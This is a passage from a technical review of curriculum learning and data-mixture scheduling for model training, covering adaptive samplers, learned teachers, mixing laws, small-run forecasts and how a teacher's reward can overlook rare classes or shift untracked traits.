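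Results on ordinary mathematics problems are less uniform. *What Makes a Good Curriculum?* reports on three models trained on 20,000 worked solutions, sorted by several measures of difficulty. With problems sorted by the number of reasoning steps, Llama3.1-8B scored 62.5 per cent on the GSM8K benchmark after random order, 60.4 after easy to hard and 70.9 after hard to easy. On the harder MATH benchmark, Gemma3-4B did best after easy to hard, scoring 25.8 per cent, compared with 21.7 after random order and 19.5 after hard to easy.

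Each of these tests had 512 problems, so the standard error is about two points. The gain of 8.4 points on GSM8K is probably more than chance, but the paper compares dozens of orders, and some would look good by luck. On MATH, all eight curricula based on problem difficulty gave Mistral-7B a lower score than random order did, although the paper states that such curricula consistently beat random order.

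The main effect of a fixed order may be to determine which problems the student practices last. In the reinforcement-learning experiments of *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026), training from easy to hard helped most on hard problems, and training from hard to easy helped most on easy ones. A uniform mixture did better overall than either order. Replaying some earlier problems helped mainly on the levels the student had already moved past.

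Random order may be less reliable than a curriculum. In *Similarity-Guided Curriculum Fine-Tuning of LLMs for Neural Architecture Synthesis* (2026), a language model learned to write code for neural networks. At most stages, its best score was about the same with random order as with a curriculum, but after one epoch of random order, none of its 15 attempts worked. No curriculum run failed completely, though 15 attempts per epoch are too few to measure reliability well.

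### Transfer between levels of difficulty

Ding and Ye offer an explanation for these mixed results. They found a different best schedule for each of their three tasks, but only the advantage of easy-to-hard order on Sudoku is clear. The Sudoku test had 1,000 puzzles and a standard error of about 1.3 points, compared with a gap of 4.1. The tests for KodCode (programming) and iGSM (mathematics) had 200 problems each and standard errors of about 3.5 points, roughly as large as the gaps between schedules.

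Their explanation uses a quantity they call relative transfer:

Re(i, j) = (gᵢ·gⱼ) / (gᵢ·gᵢ)

The numerator is the gradient product from their earlier calculation, except that i and j are now difficulty levels instead of batches. The denominator is the same product for a step on level i itself. A value of 1 means training on j helps level i as much as training on i does, and a negative value means training on j harms level i.

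The measure is asymmetric. Suppose the gradient on easy problems has length 1, the gradient on hard problems has length 3, and the angle between them is 60 degrees. Their dot product is 1 × 3 × 0.5 = 1.5, so transfer from hard to easy is 1.5/1² = 1.5, while transfer from easy to hard is 1.5/3² ≈ 0.17. Training on hard problems seems to improve performance on easy problems more than training on easy problems does, but only because the hard gradient is longer and a plain gradient step is therefore larger. The students were trained with AdamW, which largely cancels lasting differences in gradient size, so the formula may overstate transfer from hard problems.

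The sampler built on this measure moves through the levels from easy to hard and sets how much earlier material to replay. Every 25 steps, it measures transfer with eight examples per level and identifies the levels that receive less than 0.5 from the current one. Together, these levels get a larger share of the training when their average transfer is lower, and the level with the least transfer gets the largest part of that share.

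Suppose a student at level 4 has transfer values of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1 to levels 1, 2 and 3. Level 1 needs no replay. If the formula reserves half of the training for replay and its scale setting is 1, it divides that half between levels 2 and 3 in proportion to e^(−0.4) = 0.67 and e^(−0.1) = 0.90. Level 2 then gets about 21 per cent of all training and level 3 about 29 per cent. Another rule moves some training to harder levels when transfer to or from them is very strong.

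The sampler beat the best fixed schedule on all three tasks, scoring 0.231 against 0.205 on Sudoku and 0.428 against 0.390 on iGSM. With three larger students, the gains on these two tasks ranged from 1.8 to 5.9 points, except for a 20-point gain for Llama-3.2-3B on iGSM. On KodCode, the sampler beat random order by only 1.2 points, and two of the four other threshold settings that Ding and Ye tried scored below random order.

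### Order in pre-training

Roque and Velasco (2025), in *Beyond Repetition*, tested four pre-training data schedules. They used two billion tokens of educational web text and a second version in which a language model had simplified every paragraph. One schedule used the original text twice, and the other three used each version once, in different orders. The table gives average scores on five language tasks after fine-tuning on the full training sets or on much smaller ones.

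| Pre-training order | 124M, full | 124M, small | 256M, full | 256M, small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text twice | 70.9 | 64.4 | 73.9 | 65.0 |
| Both versions mixed | 71.1 | 64.8 | 75.7 | 66.9 |
| Simplified, then original | 71.4 | 65.2 | 75.3 | 65.6 |
| Original, then simplified | 71.1 | 64.4 | 75.5 | 64.8 |

The model with 124 million parameters did slightly better with simple text first, and the model with 256 million did better with the mixture. But each schedule had only one pre-training run per model size, so differences of a few tenths of a point could easily be due to chance. For the larger model with full-sized fine-tuning sets, adding the simplified text mattered more than where it came in the training order.

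The learning rate, which fell linearly during training, also complicates the comparison. If it fell to zero, its average was about three times as high in the first half as in the second, so simple-first order gave the simplified text about three times the weight of the original as well as placing it earlier.

### Rules that adapt without a trained teacher

A rule can react to the student without having a policy that someone must train. Two recent rules do this for reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, where uniform sampling can waste many attempts. If a student solves a problem with probability p and makes G attempts, the probability of getting both right and wrong answers is

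1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

If the student solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance that eight attempts include both successes and failures is 99 per cent at p = 0.5, 57 per cent at p = 0.1 and 8 per cent at p = 0.01. Otherwise, all eight attempts get the same score and the student learns nothing from them.

*Learning at the Right Pace* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides 11,500 problems into 64 clusters according to the student's internal activity. Its rule picks a cluster more often when the student's success rate on it is high. Within each cluster, the rule keeps a window of 32 problems, initially the easiest. A problem stays in the window if the student solves it in three, four or five of eight attempts. The next easier problem replaces it after fewer successes, and the next harder one after more. Computing the clusters and difficulty requires one pass over the data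 before training, and this pass takes as long as three to nine training steps.

Accuracy averaged over seven benchmarks was 6.5, 2.2 and 7.7 points higher than with uniform sampling for three student models. Ablations with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B show where the gain came from.

| Schedule | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 21.57% |
| Easy to hard, fixed beforehand | 26.77% |
| Adaptive window, no clusters | 27.08% |
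| Adaptive clusters, no window | 26.94% |
| Full rule | 28.05% |
| Full rule, but favoring clusters near 50% success | 25.53% |

A plain easy-to-hard order achieved 80 per cent of the full rule's gain. This conflicts with the results of Mordig and colleagues. The reason is unclear, though the problems here differ in topic as well as in difficulty. All methods used the same learning rate, so tuning it for uniform sampling might narrow the gap. Part of the gain may also come from formatting. On GPQA-Diamond, a science test with four options per question, accuracy rose from 20.1 per cent with uniform sampling to 27.3 per cent with the full rule. Guessing would give 25 per cent, but answers counted only if they were in the required form.

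The other rule, Re-Schedule, comes from *Scheduling Your LLM Reinforcement Learning with Reasoning Trees* (2025). It ranks problems by how much changing a few decisions would improve the student's answers. Before training, the student starts four answers to each problem. Each answer splits into four continuations every 200 tokens, producing a tree with 256 final answers. A problem's score is the largest gain in accuracy from keeping only the best branch at up to four points in the tree.

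A smaller tree shows why this differs from accuracy. Suppose two problems each have four branches with four answers per branch. In the first, one branch is entirely right and the others are entirely wrong, so accuracy is 25 per cent, but choosing the right branch at the start raises it to 100. In the second, every branch has two right answers, so accuracy is 50 per cent and choosing among the branches gains nothing. Cutting one of its branches down to a single right answer leaves 7 right answers out of 13, a gain of about four points. Sorting by accuracy would put the second problem first, while Re-Schedule starts with the first.

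With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average accuracy on six benchmarks was 44.3 per cent with GRPO alone, 46.6 with a curriculum based on accuracy, and 47.1 or 48.5 with two versions of Re-Schedule. Under the published formulas, the two versions should produce the same weights, although they are meant to shift weight from easy to hard problems at different rates. The weights depend only on how the problems are ranked, and in both versions this ranking stays the same for the first half of the schedule and then reverses at once. If the code follows the formulas, the 1.4-point gap between them is chance, and much of their lead over the accuracy-based curriculum could be too. Reversing the schedule lowered accuracy to 45.7 and 44.7 per cent, still slightly above GRPO alone.

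Building Re-Schedule's trees adds 49 per cent to training time. A tree with 27 final answers adds only 7 per cent and keeps 3.2 points of a 4-point gain. Re-Schedule measures the student only once, before training, so unlike the rule of Xu and colleagues, it does not adjust to the student's later progress.

### Data mixtures against equal shares

For mixtures of text, the simplest baseline is stratified sampling, which gives every source an equal share. *Aioli* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compared it with five existing methods on six combinations of sources, using models with 160 million parameters. The measure was perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better. With equal shares, perplexity ranged from 16.5 to 47.2.

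| Method | Extra training runs | Better than equal shares | Best change | Worst change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid search | 10 | 4 of 6 | −0.65 | +0.49 |
| Data Mixing Laws | 10 | 4 of 6 | −0.64 | +1.64 |
| Skill-It | One per source | 5 of 6 | −0.73 | +0.55 |
| DoReMi | 2 | 3 of 6 | −0.39 | +6.90 |
| DoGE | 1 | 1 of 6 | −0.68 | +1.84 |
| Aioli | 0 | 6 of 6 | −0.44 | −0.20 |

Chen and colleagues traced the failures to how the methods estimate the effect of each source. Skill-It, DoReMi and DoGE all raise a source's share when they estimate that this will lower the total loss. The estimate comes from a table of how much training on each source lowers the loss on every source. DoReMi sets every entry between two different sources to zero, so its estimates leave out any benefit that training on one source has for the others. Across the smaller combinations, methods with a more accurate table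 tended to do better.

Aioli, the researchers' own method, measures the table during the student's run. In each round it trains briefly on mixtures dominated by one source at a time, records how the loss on every source changes, and solves for the entries. It then adjusts the shares for the rest of the round. Aioli reliably improves perplexity, but only slightly, by less than 1 per cent with all seven sources. Grid search did better on four of the combinations but used ten extra runs.

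The measure also favors equal shares, because it counts every source equally. A developer who mainly wants a model to learn mathematics would need a different target. Adjusting the shares during training helped more when the initial shares were poor. With all seven sources, shares that Data Mixing Laws chose from shortened runs gave a perplexity of 37.7, compared with 26.4 for equal shares. Adjusting the Data Mixing Laws shares with Aioli during the full run lowered the perplexity to 25.7.

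Later comparisons are inconclusive. *DataFlex* (2026) reports that DoReMi and an online bandit both beat a fixed mixture on MMLU, but that mixture used the natural proportions of the text, with over half from one web crawl. With Llama-3.2-3B, the fixed mixture scored 25.17 per cent on MMLU, where guessing gives 25, and the bandit had worse perplexity. *TiKMiX* (2025) reports gains over a hand-designed mixture and over earlier regression and proxy-model methods.

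### The case for learned teachers

Few of these results are direct evidence against learned teachers. The negative findings mostly concern fixed orders, and if the best order changes with the task, a method that can discover it is more useful than a better default. A learned teacher can also combine many signals that would be hard for a person to put into one formula. *Actor-Curator* mostly beat SEC, a simpler bandit, the Data Mixing Agent transferred to programming without retraining, and SOAR's teacher helped a student that had failed every available problem.

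But the adaptive rules are strong alternatives to learned teachers and usually need less computation. No published study appears to compare a learned teacher with Xu and colleagues' rule, or with Aioli, on the same student and with the same total computation. The gains in the table below therefore come from different students and tests, so their sizes can't be compared between rows.

| Schedule | Extra cost | Adapts to the student | Transparency | Measured gain over random order or uniform sampling |
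|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designed | Ranking the data and trying several orders | No | Complete: anyone can read the order | About zero on synthetic reasoning (Mordig and colleagues); +4.1 points on Sudoku, −2.7 on KodCode (Ding and Ye) |
| Self-paced | Computing the current loss of each example | Through the loss only | One-line rule with a known effect on the objective | +0.3 points on IMDB (2018 keep-or-drop study) |
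| Adaptive rule | From a few training steps to about half a training run | Usually throughout training; Re-Schedule only at the start | Readable formula, but the schedule depends on the run | +2.2 to +7.7 points on average (Xu and colleagues); about +4 for the better version of Re-Schedule |
| Learned teacher | 9 to 19 per cent of training time (*Actor-Curator*); about one full run (Data Mixing Agent); about 50 runs (2018 teacher on MNIST) | Usually throughout training | Needs logs, altered inputs or a readable copy | −2 to +17 points, depending on the benchmark (*Actor-Curator* with Qwen2.5-3B); +0.9 on IMDB (2018 teacher) |

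## Predicting what a schedule will teach

Anyone with a frozen teacher's weights and current inputs can compute its next choice. For the 2018 keep-or-drop teacher, this takes one pass through a very small network and requires no theory of how students learn.

But the calculation predicts only the teacher's next choice. Most of the inputs after that come from the student, so predicting the thousandth choice requires knowing what the student will be like after the first 999. For a teacher that reacts to its student, predicting even the schedule requires a model of learning or a trial run. Rough forecasts from experience are easier. For example, the teacher in *Actor-Curator* moved gradually from easier to harder problems and would probably do so again with a similar student.

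Even someone who knows the whole schedule, as Ding and Ye did with their easy-to-hard order, still has to predict the student.

### Scheduling as a series of decisions

Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel (2026), in *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models*, set out what a full forecast would have to contain. They treat scheduling as a decision process one level above the student's own training. Their students are reinforcement-learning agents, so the state of this process is the student's current policy, π. An action is a choice of tasks for the next stretch of training. A transition probability gives the chance that training student π on those tasks produces some new student π′. After N decisions, the result is

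J = Σ w(m) · P(m; π_N)

where P(m; π) is the student's performance on task m and w(m) is the importance of that task. Forecasting the teacher's next choice requires only the teacher's policy. Forecasting J also requires the transition probabilities, and nobody has a formula for these when the student is a large network.

Final performance equals initial performance plus all the changes along the way. This suggests a shortcut, which is to pick the task whose own score will rise most in the next step. Pappalardo and colleagues show that the shortcut is optimal when three conditions hold together:

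- All tasks are equally important.
- Training on one task has no immediate effect, on average, on performance at any other.
- Training on one task does not change how much the student can expect to gain from later training.

If the tasks differ only in importance, the teacher can multiply each expected gain by w(m). If tasks affect one another immediately, it must add up the gains and losses on all of them. Effects on later learning are the hardest to include, because the value of a choice then depends on every choice that follows.

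Suppose each step on task A adds 2 points. A step on task B adds only 1 point, but once the student has learned B, each step on A adds 4.

| Order | First step | Second step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then A | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| A, then B | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| B, then A | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| B, then B | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The shortcut picks A twice and loses a point, and the loss grows with longer training. Over N steps, A alone gives 2N points, while one step of B followed by A for the rest gives 4N − 3, so after ten steps the totals are 20 and 37. A teacher that tracks recent learning progress has no basis for starting with B, because it has recorded 2 points for A and 1 for B. If it tries B by chance, it credits the extra gains to A, and B still looks like the weaker task.

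Recent progress is also an imperfect guide to A and B themselves. The measurements are noisy and were taken on an earlier version of the student. For a task the student has never solved, recorded progress is zero whether the student is close to solving it or far from it.

A single reward at the end of the run, as in the 2018 system, includes delayed effects, but the teacher's output still doesn't predict how a given choice will affect the student.

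### Asking a language model which tasks help others

Pappalardo and colleagues tested whether a language model could supply some of the missing information. The student agents played Craftax, a survival game in which they explored a new world in each episode, gathered materials, made tools and fought creatures. The researchers wrote 256 goals, from seeing a cow to killing monsters on the last of nine floors.

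The researchers asked Gemini 3.7 Flash, for each of the 65,280 ordered pairs of goals, whether learning the first goal would improve performance on the second or make later training on it more productive. They asked about each pair five times, listing the goals in a different order each time. The strength of a link is the share of the five answers that included it.

The teacher uses these links to estimate the "downstream potential" of each goal. For every other goal that the student has not yet mastered, it finds the strongest chain of at most two links, multiplies the link strengths together, and multiplies by 0.3 for each link. If four of the five answers connect a wooden pickaxe to placing a furnace, the pickaxe gets 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 for the furnace, times the furnace's importance. The teacher then chooses goals mostly in proportion to

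√(size of recent progress) × (importance + downstream potential)

after rescaling the two terms in the bracket. In the example with A and B, a link from B to A would raise B's score before the student had gained anything from it.

For each goal that the student hardly ever achieves, the language model also either classifies the goal as suitable for direct training from the start or lists one to three other goals that the student should achieve first. As success on those other goals rises, the teacher has the student try the difficult goal more often.

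In the main experiment, only one target goal counted, and the other 255 were available for practice. The table gives average success over five runs of about 1.5 billion game steps.

| Target | Learning progress only | With the language model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the Dungeon | 2% | 44% |
| Hold 64 pieces of wood | 0% | 17% |
| Place a furnace | 0% | 79% |

On a fourth target, defeating a skeleton, both teachers finished at a similar level, but the one with the language model's answers reached it sooner. Students that practiced only the target had no success on any of the four targets.

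The progress-only teacher was at a disadvantage because all the importance was on the target, which left it no basis for choosing between practice goals. Pappalardo and colleagues therefore also tested it with half the importance on the other goals. This sped up learning on the skeleton, but success on wood and the furnace stayed at zero. The size of the gains is uncertain, since results on the Dungeon had a standard deviation of 27 points between runs. Results also depended on the settings. Average success on the Dungeon was 16 per cent with chains of only one link and 54 per cent with chains of up to three.

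As a control, the researchers shuffled the goal names on the map of links, so the links no longer matched the game. Some of the benefit remained, but in successful runs on the Dungeon and the furnace, the shuffled map happened to give high potential to a real prerequisite, such as approaching the ladder. A few correct links may therefore be enough, which is encouraging for the method but makes its success weaker evidence that the whole map is accurate. The researchers tested the map by how well students learned with it and did not compare individual links with measured transfer.

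When all 256 goals counted equally, the teacher that used the language model's answers brought some early gains over the one that used learning progress alone, but both ended at about the same level. The gain lasted when students could use behavior learned for another goal as a subroutine. Average success was then 31.3 per cent with the language model's answers and 25.5 per cent with learning progress alone.

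These links provide forecasts about particular abilities, which few other teachers offer. But they predict only that a benefit will occur, not how large it will be, and a teacher that relies on them gets no warning when practice on one goal will damage another.

### What a regret bound promises

*Actor-Curator* offers a different kind of forecast, a theorem about how much the teacher can lose. Its regret is at most of the order of

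T^(2/3) · V^(1/3)

Regret is the total utility that the teacher gives up by not always picking the best problem among the available candidates. The utility of a problem is its contribution to the student's overall improvement at that step, rescaled for the theorem to lie between 0 and 1. T is the number of steps at which the teacher chooses. V measures how fast the utilities change. To compute it, take the largest change in any problem's utility from one step to the next, and add up these changes over the run:

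V = Σ max |uₜ(x) − uₜ₋₁(x)|

The exponents come from a trade-off in the proof, which divides training into blocks of L steps and restarts the teacher for each block. Finding the useful problems within a block loses about √L in utility, or about T/√L over all T/L blocks. Treating the utilities as constant within each block loses about L·V in total. Longer blocks reduce the first loss and increase the second. The two are equal at L = (T/V)^(2/3), where each is T^(2/3)·V^(1/3).

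| T | V | Block length | Bound | Bound per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 22 | 22 | 0.22 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 100 | 100 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 8 | 25 | 200 | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1.00 |

If V stays fixed, the average loss per step shrinks as training continues. If utilities change by a large amount at every step, V grows in proportion to T and the bound allows the largest possible loss.

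The table leaves out a constant factor, which is unspecified in the theorem and may be large. One term in the proof contains (1 − e)/e, where e is the share of choices that the teacher must spread evenly over the candidates. This term is 1 when e is 0.5 and 99 when e is 0.01. The bound also leaves out the utility lost through this forced exploration, which grows in proportion to T. The proof covers a teacher that keeps a table of probabilities, but the real teacher is a neural network. The theorem therefore supports the general design but cannot provide a number for an actual run of 100 steps.

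Even an exact bound would not show which abilities the student acquires, because utility sums gains across problems. Suppose half the problems are algebra and half are geometry, all equally important. If one student improves by 10 points only on algebra and another by 10 points only on geometry, their total utility is the same, and a teacher could have equally low regret with either.

Low regret does not guarantee the best total either. In the example with A and B, a teacher that picks A twice has zero regret, because A has the higher utility at both steps. V is also zero, yet the student ends with 4 points when it could have had 5. Regret compares each choice with the alternatives for the student at that moment, and does not account for how other choices would have changed the student.

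### Forecasts from small runs

A more direct way to forecast a student's performance is to train smaller students first. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) did this for fixed mixtures of text in *RegMix*, one of the baselines for the Data Mixing Agent. They trained 512 models with 1 million parameters each, all on different mixtures of 17 sources, and fitted a regression that predicts a model's loss on web text from its mixture. They then used the regression to rank 64 new mixtures for models a thousand times larger, trained on 25 times as much text. The rank correlation between predicted and actual order was 0.97, where 1 means identical order. The small runs together took about 2 per cent of the computation for one large run.

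The method assumes that the ranking of mixtures stays the same as models and training runs grow, and in this test it nearly did. But the regression predicted only the loss on web text, and the mixture affects some abilities much more than others. Across the 64 large models, accuracy ranged from 18.9 to 33.5 per cent on Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, but only from 32.4 to 33.9 per cent on Social IQA, a set of questions about everyday social situations.

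*RegMix-D* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) extended RegMix to schedules that change during training. Small runs produce a loss at every stage, so a regression on these losses can predict a good mixture for each stage. One version sets the entire schedule before the large student starts training, which makes the schedule itself fully predictable. With a 1-billion-parameter student, RegMix-D beat RegMix over 13 tasks, even with a quarter of the small-run computation.

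Other researchers fit a formula. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixing Laws*, found that the loss on a domain i follows the mixture in a regular way, approximately

Lᵢ = cᵢ + kᵢ · exp(Σ tᵢⱼhⱼ)

where hⱼ is the share of domain j and the other letters are constants to fit. Each tᵢⱼ describes how text from j affects the loss on i. Take c = 2, k = 1, and t = −2 for the domain itself and −0.5 for the only other one. Raising the domain's own share from 20 to 50 and then 80 per cent lowers its predicted loss from 2.45 to 2.29 and then 2.18.

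The conference version of *Data Mixing Laws* (2025) reports that a 1-billion-parameter model trained on the formula's recommended mixture performed about as well as one trained for 48 per cent more steps on the default mixture. The formula also predicted the share of old text needed to keep a model from losing earlier abilities during further training. This prediction is more useful for control than a prediction of lower average loss, because it concerns a specific harm.

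### When small runs mislead

Does the best mixture change with the size of the model? Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, compared two formulas that give different answers. The additive one is

L = E + 1/(Σ Cᵢhᵢ^γᵢ) + A/N^α + B/D^β

for a model with N parameters trained on D tokens. The shares h appear only in the second term, so the best mixture is the same for every N and D. In the joint formula, A and B also depend on the shares, and the best mixture can shift with scale.

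The researchers fitted both formulas to language models with 0.4 to 1.4 billion parameters and tested them on models with 3 and 7 billion. The joint formula is more flexible, so it fits the smaller models at least as well. On the larger models, it was more accurate for scientific papers (an average error of 1.62 per cent against 2.09) but less accurate for code (2.51 per cent against 1.17), books and two collections of web text. These results don't settle whether the best mixture changes with scale, and the test at 7 billion parameters covered only one mixture.

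When text is scarce, the effect of a schedule can change with the length of the run. Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026), in *Repetition Mismatch*, point out that a small source repeats more often in a longer run. Suppose a source of 100 million tokens makes up a fifth of the training text. In a run of 10 billion tokens, the student sees it 20 times. In a trial run one-sixteenth as long, with the same shares, the student sees it 1.25 times, so the trial does not reveal the harm from heavy repetition. To fix this, Zhou and colleagues also cut the source to one-sixteenth of its size, which restores the 20 repetitions.

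The test used Wikipedia articles and web text. For a model with 1.17 billion parameters, the forecast of the best share of web text from a single short run was off by 85 percentage points without the correction and by 10 points with it. For the smallest model, however, the correction raised the error from 25 to 55 points. For the largest model, a straight line through two uncorrected runs of different lengths came within 9 points. Those runs used 19 per cent of the full token budget, compared with about 6 per cent for the single corrected run. Measuring the trend can therefore give a good forecast without the correction, but it uses more tokens.

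The learning rate can mislead a small run too. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, trained a small model on a web collection and on a version with more duplicates removed. The original collection gave better results at one learning rate, and the stricter version at a slightly higher one. The researchers explain this with an approximation for a single gradient step, which changes the held-out loss by about

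−η(g_val·g) + ½η²(gᵀHg)

The first term is the product of gradients from Ding and Ye's calculation. The second term depends on H, which describes how the held-out loss curves, and grows with the square of the learning rate η. Suppose one dataset has a gradient product of 1 and a curvature term gᵀHg of 10, and another has 0.8 and 2. At η = 0.01, the changes in loss are −0.0095 and −0.0079, so the first dataset lowers the loss more. At η = 0.1, they are −0.05 and −0.07, so the second does.

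Their remedy is to train the small model at a very low learning rate, where the first term dominates. Across 23 ways of preparing data, this raised the rank correlation between the small model's results and those of a carefully tuned 1-billion-parameter model to above 0.95. The small model learns very little at this rate, but it is needed only to rank the datasets.

Knowing why a formula works would help researchers judge when to trust it. Dai and Zheng (2026), in *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws*, call the fitted formulas "black boxes" and propose an explanation. In their account, domains share common skills, such as basic grammar, but each has its own rare ones. A model can learn only a limited number of skills. Giving one domain a larger share of the training data makes its rare skills more worth learning, at the expense of other domains' rare skills.

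As a simplified example, suppose a model has room for 300 specialized skills, two domains have no skills in common, and in each domain the frequency of a skill falls with the square of its rank. The loss from unlearned skills in a domain is then proportional to 1/x, where x is the number of skills the model has learned there. The best division of the 300 places is in proportion to the square roots of the domains' shares of the training data. With equal shares, each domain gets 150 skills. With shares of 80 and 20 per cent, they get 200 and 100, so the loss from unlearned skills falls by a quarter in the first domain and rises by half in the second.

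This account predicts that the student will lack the rarest skills of the domain whose share fell, whereas a regret bound does not predict which abilities will be missing. Dai and Zheng tested the account's predictions of loss, which were more accurate than those of earlier formulas and carried over to larger models. Testing the prediction about skills would require questions sorted by how often each skill occurs in the training text.

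Developers can also fit a formula to a particular benchmark, as in *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy* (2026). Under the simpler version of that law, the best mixture gives the most helpful domains the largest permitted share and the rest the smallest, so the result depends largely on the limits that a person sets.

All these methods forecast the effect of a mixture, or a schedule of mixtures, chosen before training. They would be harder to apply to a teacher that adapts the schedule to its student, because the small student and the large one would receive different schedules.

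### Students simple enough to solve

Some theorists study students simple enough that the effect of any schedule can be calculated. In this literature, a "teacher" is usually a fixed network that supplies the correct labels and does not control the schedule. *An Analytical Theory of Curriculum Learning in Teacher-Student Networks* (2021) analyzes a student that must learn which of its inputs determine the label and which are noise. Harder examples have more noise. When there are very many inputs, chance differences between runs average out, and equations for a few summary quantities give the student's average learning curve.

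The equations show that easy-to-hard order speeds up learning when examples arrive one after another and the student cannot return to them, but not when it can store and replay them. This agrees with the large study of image classifiers, in which curricula helped mainly when training was short. The theory also suggests preserving the benefit with a penalty that makes the student's parameters in the later phase stay close to the values it learned in the earlier one. With this penalty, the order can greatly improve final performance.

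*A statistical physics framework for optimal learning* (2025) computes the best schedule for such a student. Good performance requires large, accurate weights on the relevant inputs and small weights on the irrelevant ones. Strong regularization shrinks all weights, so the irrelevant ones stay small anyway, and the best schedule runs from hard to easy. But when the researchers also adjusted the learning rate properly, easy-to-hard order was best in every setting they considered. Even in a fully solvable model, the best order depends on the regularization and learning rate as well as the data.

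Theory of this kind can also predict the effects of mixing data. *When do data mixtures improve scaling laws?* (2026) analyzes a linear model that learns from a target domain and an auxiliary one. In the model, mixing makes the target loss fall faster as data increases, but only if auxiliary data grows at a suitable rate relative to target data. In tests on language data, mixing clearly helped when the growth setting was 1.25, but not at 0.75 or 1.75. It also failed to help when word frequencies in the two domains were too similar, as the theory predicts.

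The agreement is qualitative, which is probably the most to expect from models this simple. Researchers can use them to identify what a forecast must include, such as replay, regularization and the learning rate, but not to obtain the transition probabilities for a large language model.

### What transfer to new students shows

A teacher that works with new students must have learned something that applies to more than one student. The 2018 teacher sped up training for a deeper network and for a different image task, and the Data Mixing Agent worked without retraining for students with different pre-training text. It is therefore reasonable to predict that a similar student will probably benefit too. Yang and colleagues report results that can be used to check whether the student's abilities can also be predicted. The table shows average benchmark scores before and after training with the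 same frozen agent, which here set only the shares of general and target text.

| Student's pre-training text and new field | General: before | General: after | New field: before | New field: after | New field: trained on it alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCLM, mathematics | 52.80 | 54.04 | 8.85 | 33.02 | 32.80 |
| FineWeb-Edu, mathematics | 52.37 | 52.13 | 8.20 | 32.19 | 32.53 |
| Nemotron-CC, mathematics | 52.80 | 53.71 | 9.07 | 29.98 | 32.10 |
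| DCLM, programming | 52.80 | 50.86 | 11.40 | 28.05 | 32.55 |

Someone who had seen only the first row could have predicted the large gain in the new field for the other three students. Their estimate for mathematics would have been about right for the second student and 3 points too high for the third. They would also have expected programming to reach the level of training on code alone, but it fell 4.5 points short. General ability rose in the first row but declined for two of the other three students, in one case by only 0.24 points. Yang and colleagues suggest that some of what the agent learned is specific to mathematics.

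The agent can succeed even if no one can predict these differences, because it adjusts the mixture to the student's scores during training. This works only for what the scores measure, and two students with the same average can differ on individual tests. The first and third students scored 59.2 and 54.3 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 22.8 and 22.9 per cent on the harder MATH benchmark.

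A teacher's past success can also be a poor guide to where transfer will fail. The 2020 reweighting teacher's results with its original student gave no sign that it would harm a deeper network, although its dependence on that student's hidden layer was a warning. A short trial with the deeper network would have been a safer way to predict the outcome than relying on the earlier results or the hidden-layer dependence.

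## Controlling what the student learns

Developers who cannot predict what a schedule will teach the student can still inspect most of the process. They write the teacher's reward and its list of permitted actions, and they can log every choice it makes. They cannot see the reasons for those choices, which are hidden in the policy's weights.

This is arguably enough. The log contains every example the student trained on, so anyone can search it, count what went in and train another student on it. The permitted actions also limit the damage a teacher can do. The 2018 keep-or-drop teacher could only leave out examples from a set people had already collected, so it could not introduce anything new. Developers also don't understand the internals of an ordinary student, which trains on shuffled data. They test it and use it if it passes, and they can do the same with a student that had a teacher.

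The first objection is the size of the log. One pass over the MNIST images took 28,500 decisions, and a language model's log can run to billions of words. A reviewer who reads 300 random entries has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one instance of a problem that affects 1 per cent of the log's entries, but only a 26 per cent chance if it affects 0.1 per cent. The log also covers only one run, and an adaptive teacher might choose differently with another student.

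The more serious objection is that training a teacher selects for whatever raises its reward, including any shortcut that the designer overlooked. If developers test the student with the same measure that they used as the reward, they will not detect the shortcut. Random order can also leave a student with weaknesses, but it does not select for weaknesses that the tests miss. Whether the visible parts are enough therefore depends mainly on the reward, and on having tests that are not part of it.

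### What the reward leaves out

Suppose the held-out set has 1,000 images, ten of them from a rare class, and the teacher's reward is the student's overall accuracy. The table compares a student trained on all the data with one whose teacher dropped every image of the rare class.

| Training | Accuracy on common classes | Accuracy on rare class | Overall accuracy | Average of the two groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
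| All classes | 90% | 60% | 89.7% | 75.0% |
| Rare class dropped | 91% | 0% | 90.1% | 45.5% |

The teacher gets a higher reward for the second student, even though that student fails completely on the rare class. Dropping the class increases the teacher's reward if accuracy on the other classes rises by more than 0.61 points. Leaving out 1 per cent of the data would not usually raise accuracy that much, but it might if the student often confuses the rare class with a common one.

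The teacher can also neglect the rare class when doing so brings no offsetting gain. An accuracy of 90 per cent measured on 1,000 images has a standard error of about 0.9 points, while losing the rare class lowers accuracy by 0.6 points. That drop is smaller than the noise in a single measurement, so the teacher would need many episodes to learn to avoid it.

A reward for speed, like the 2018 teacher's, has the same gap. A student that classifies 97 per cent of the common images correctly and none of the rare ones still passes a threshold of 96 per cent. In *Actor-Curator*, a problem's utility includes its share of the final evaluation. If a topic makes up 1 per cent of that evaluation, raising the student's success on it from 0 to 50 per cent adds half a percentage point to the overall score, about as much as a half-point improvement on everything else.

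Rewards can also change traits that they do not measure. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests this on small language models trained by reinforcement learning. Each possible answer to a prompt either had a trait or lacked it, and the reward depended only on a separate measure of quality. The trait became more common during training if it was positively correlated with quality, and rarer if it was negatively correlated. A trait that no answer displayed could not change. The changes closely followed the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology. In the equation's simplest form, the change in a trait's frequency is proportional to the covariance between the trait and success.

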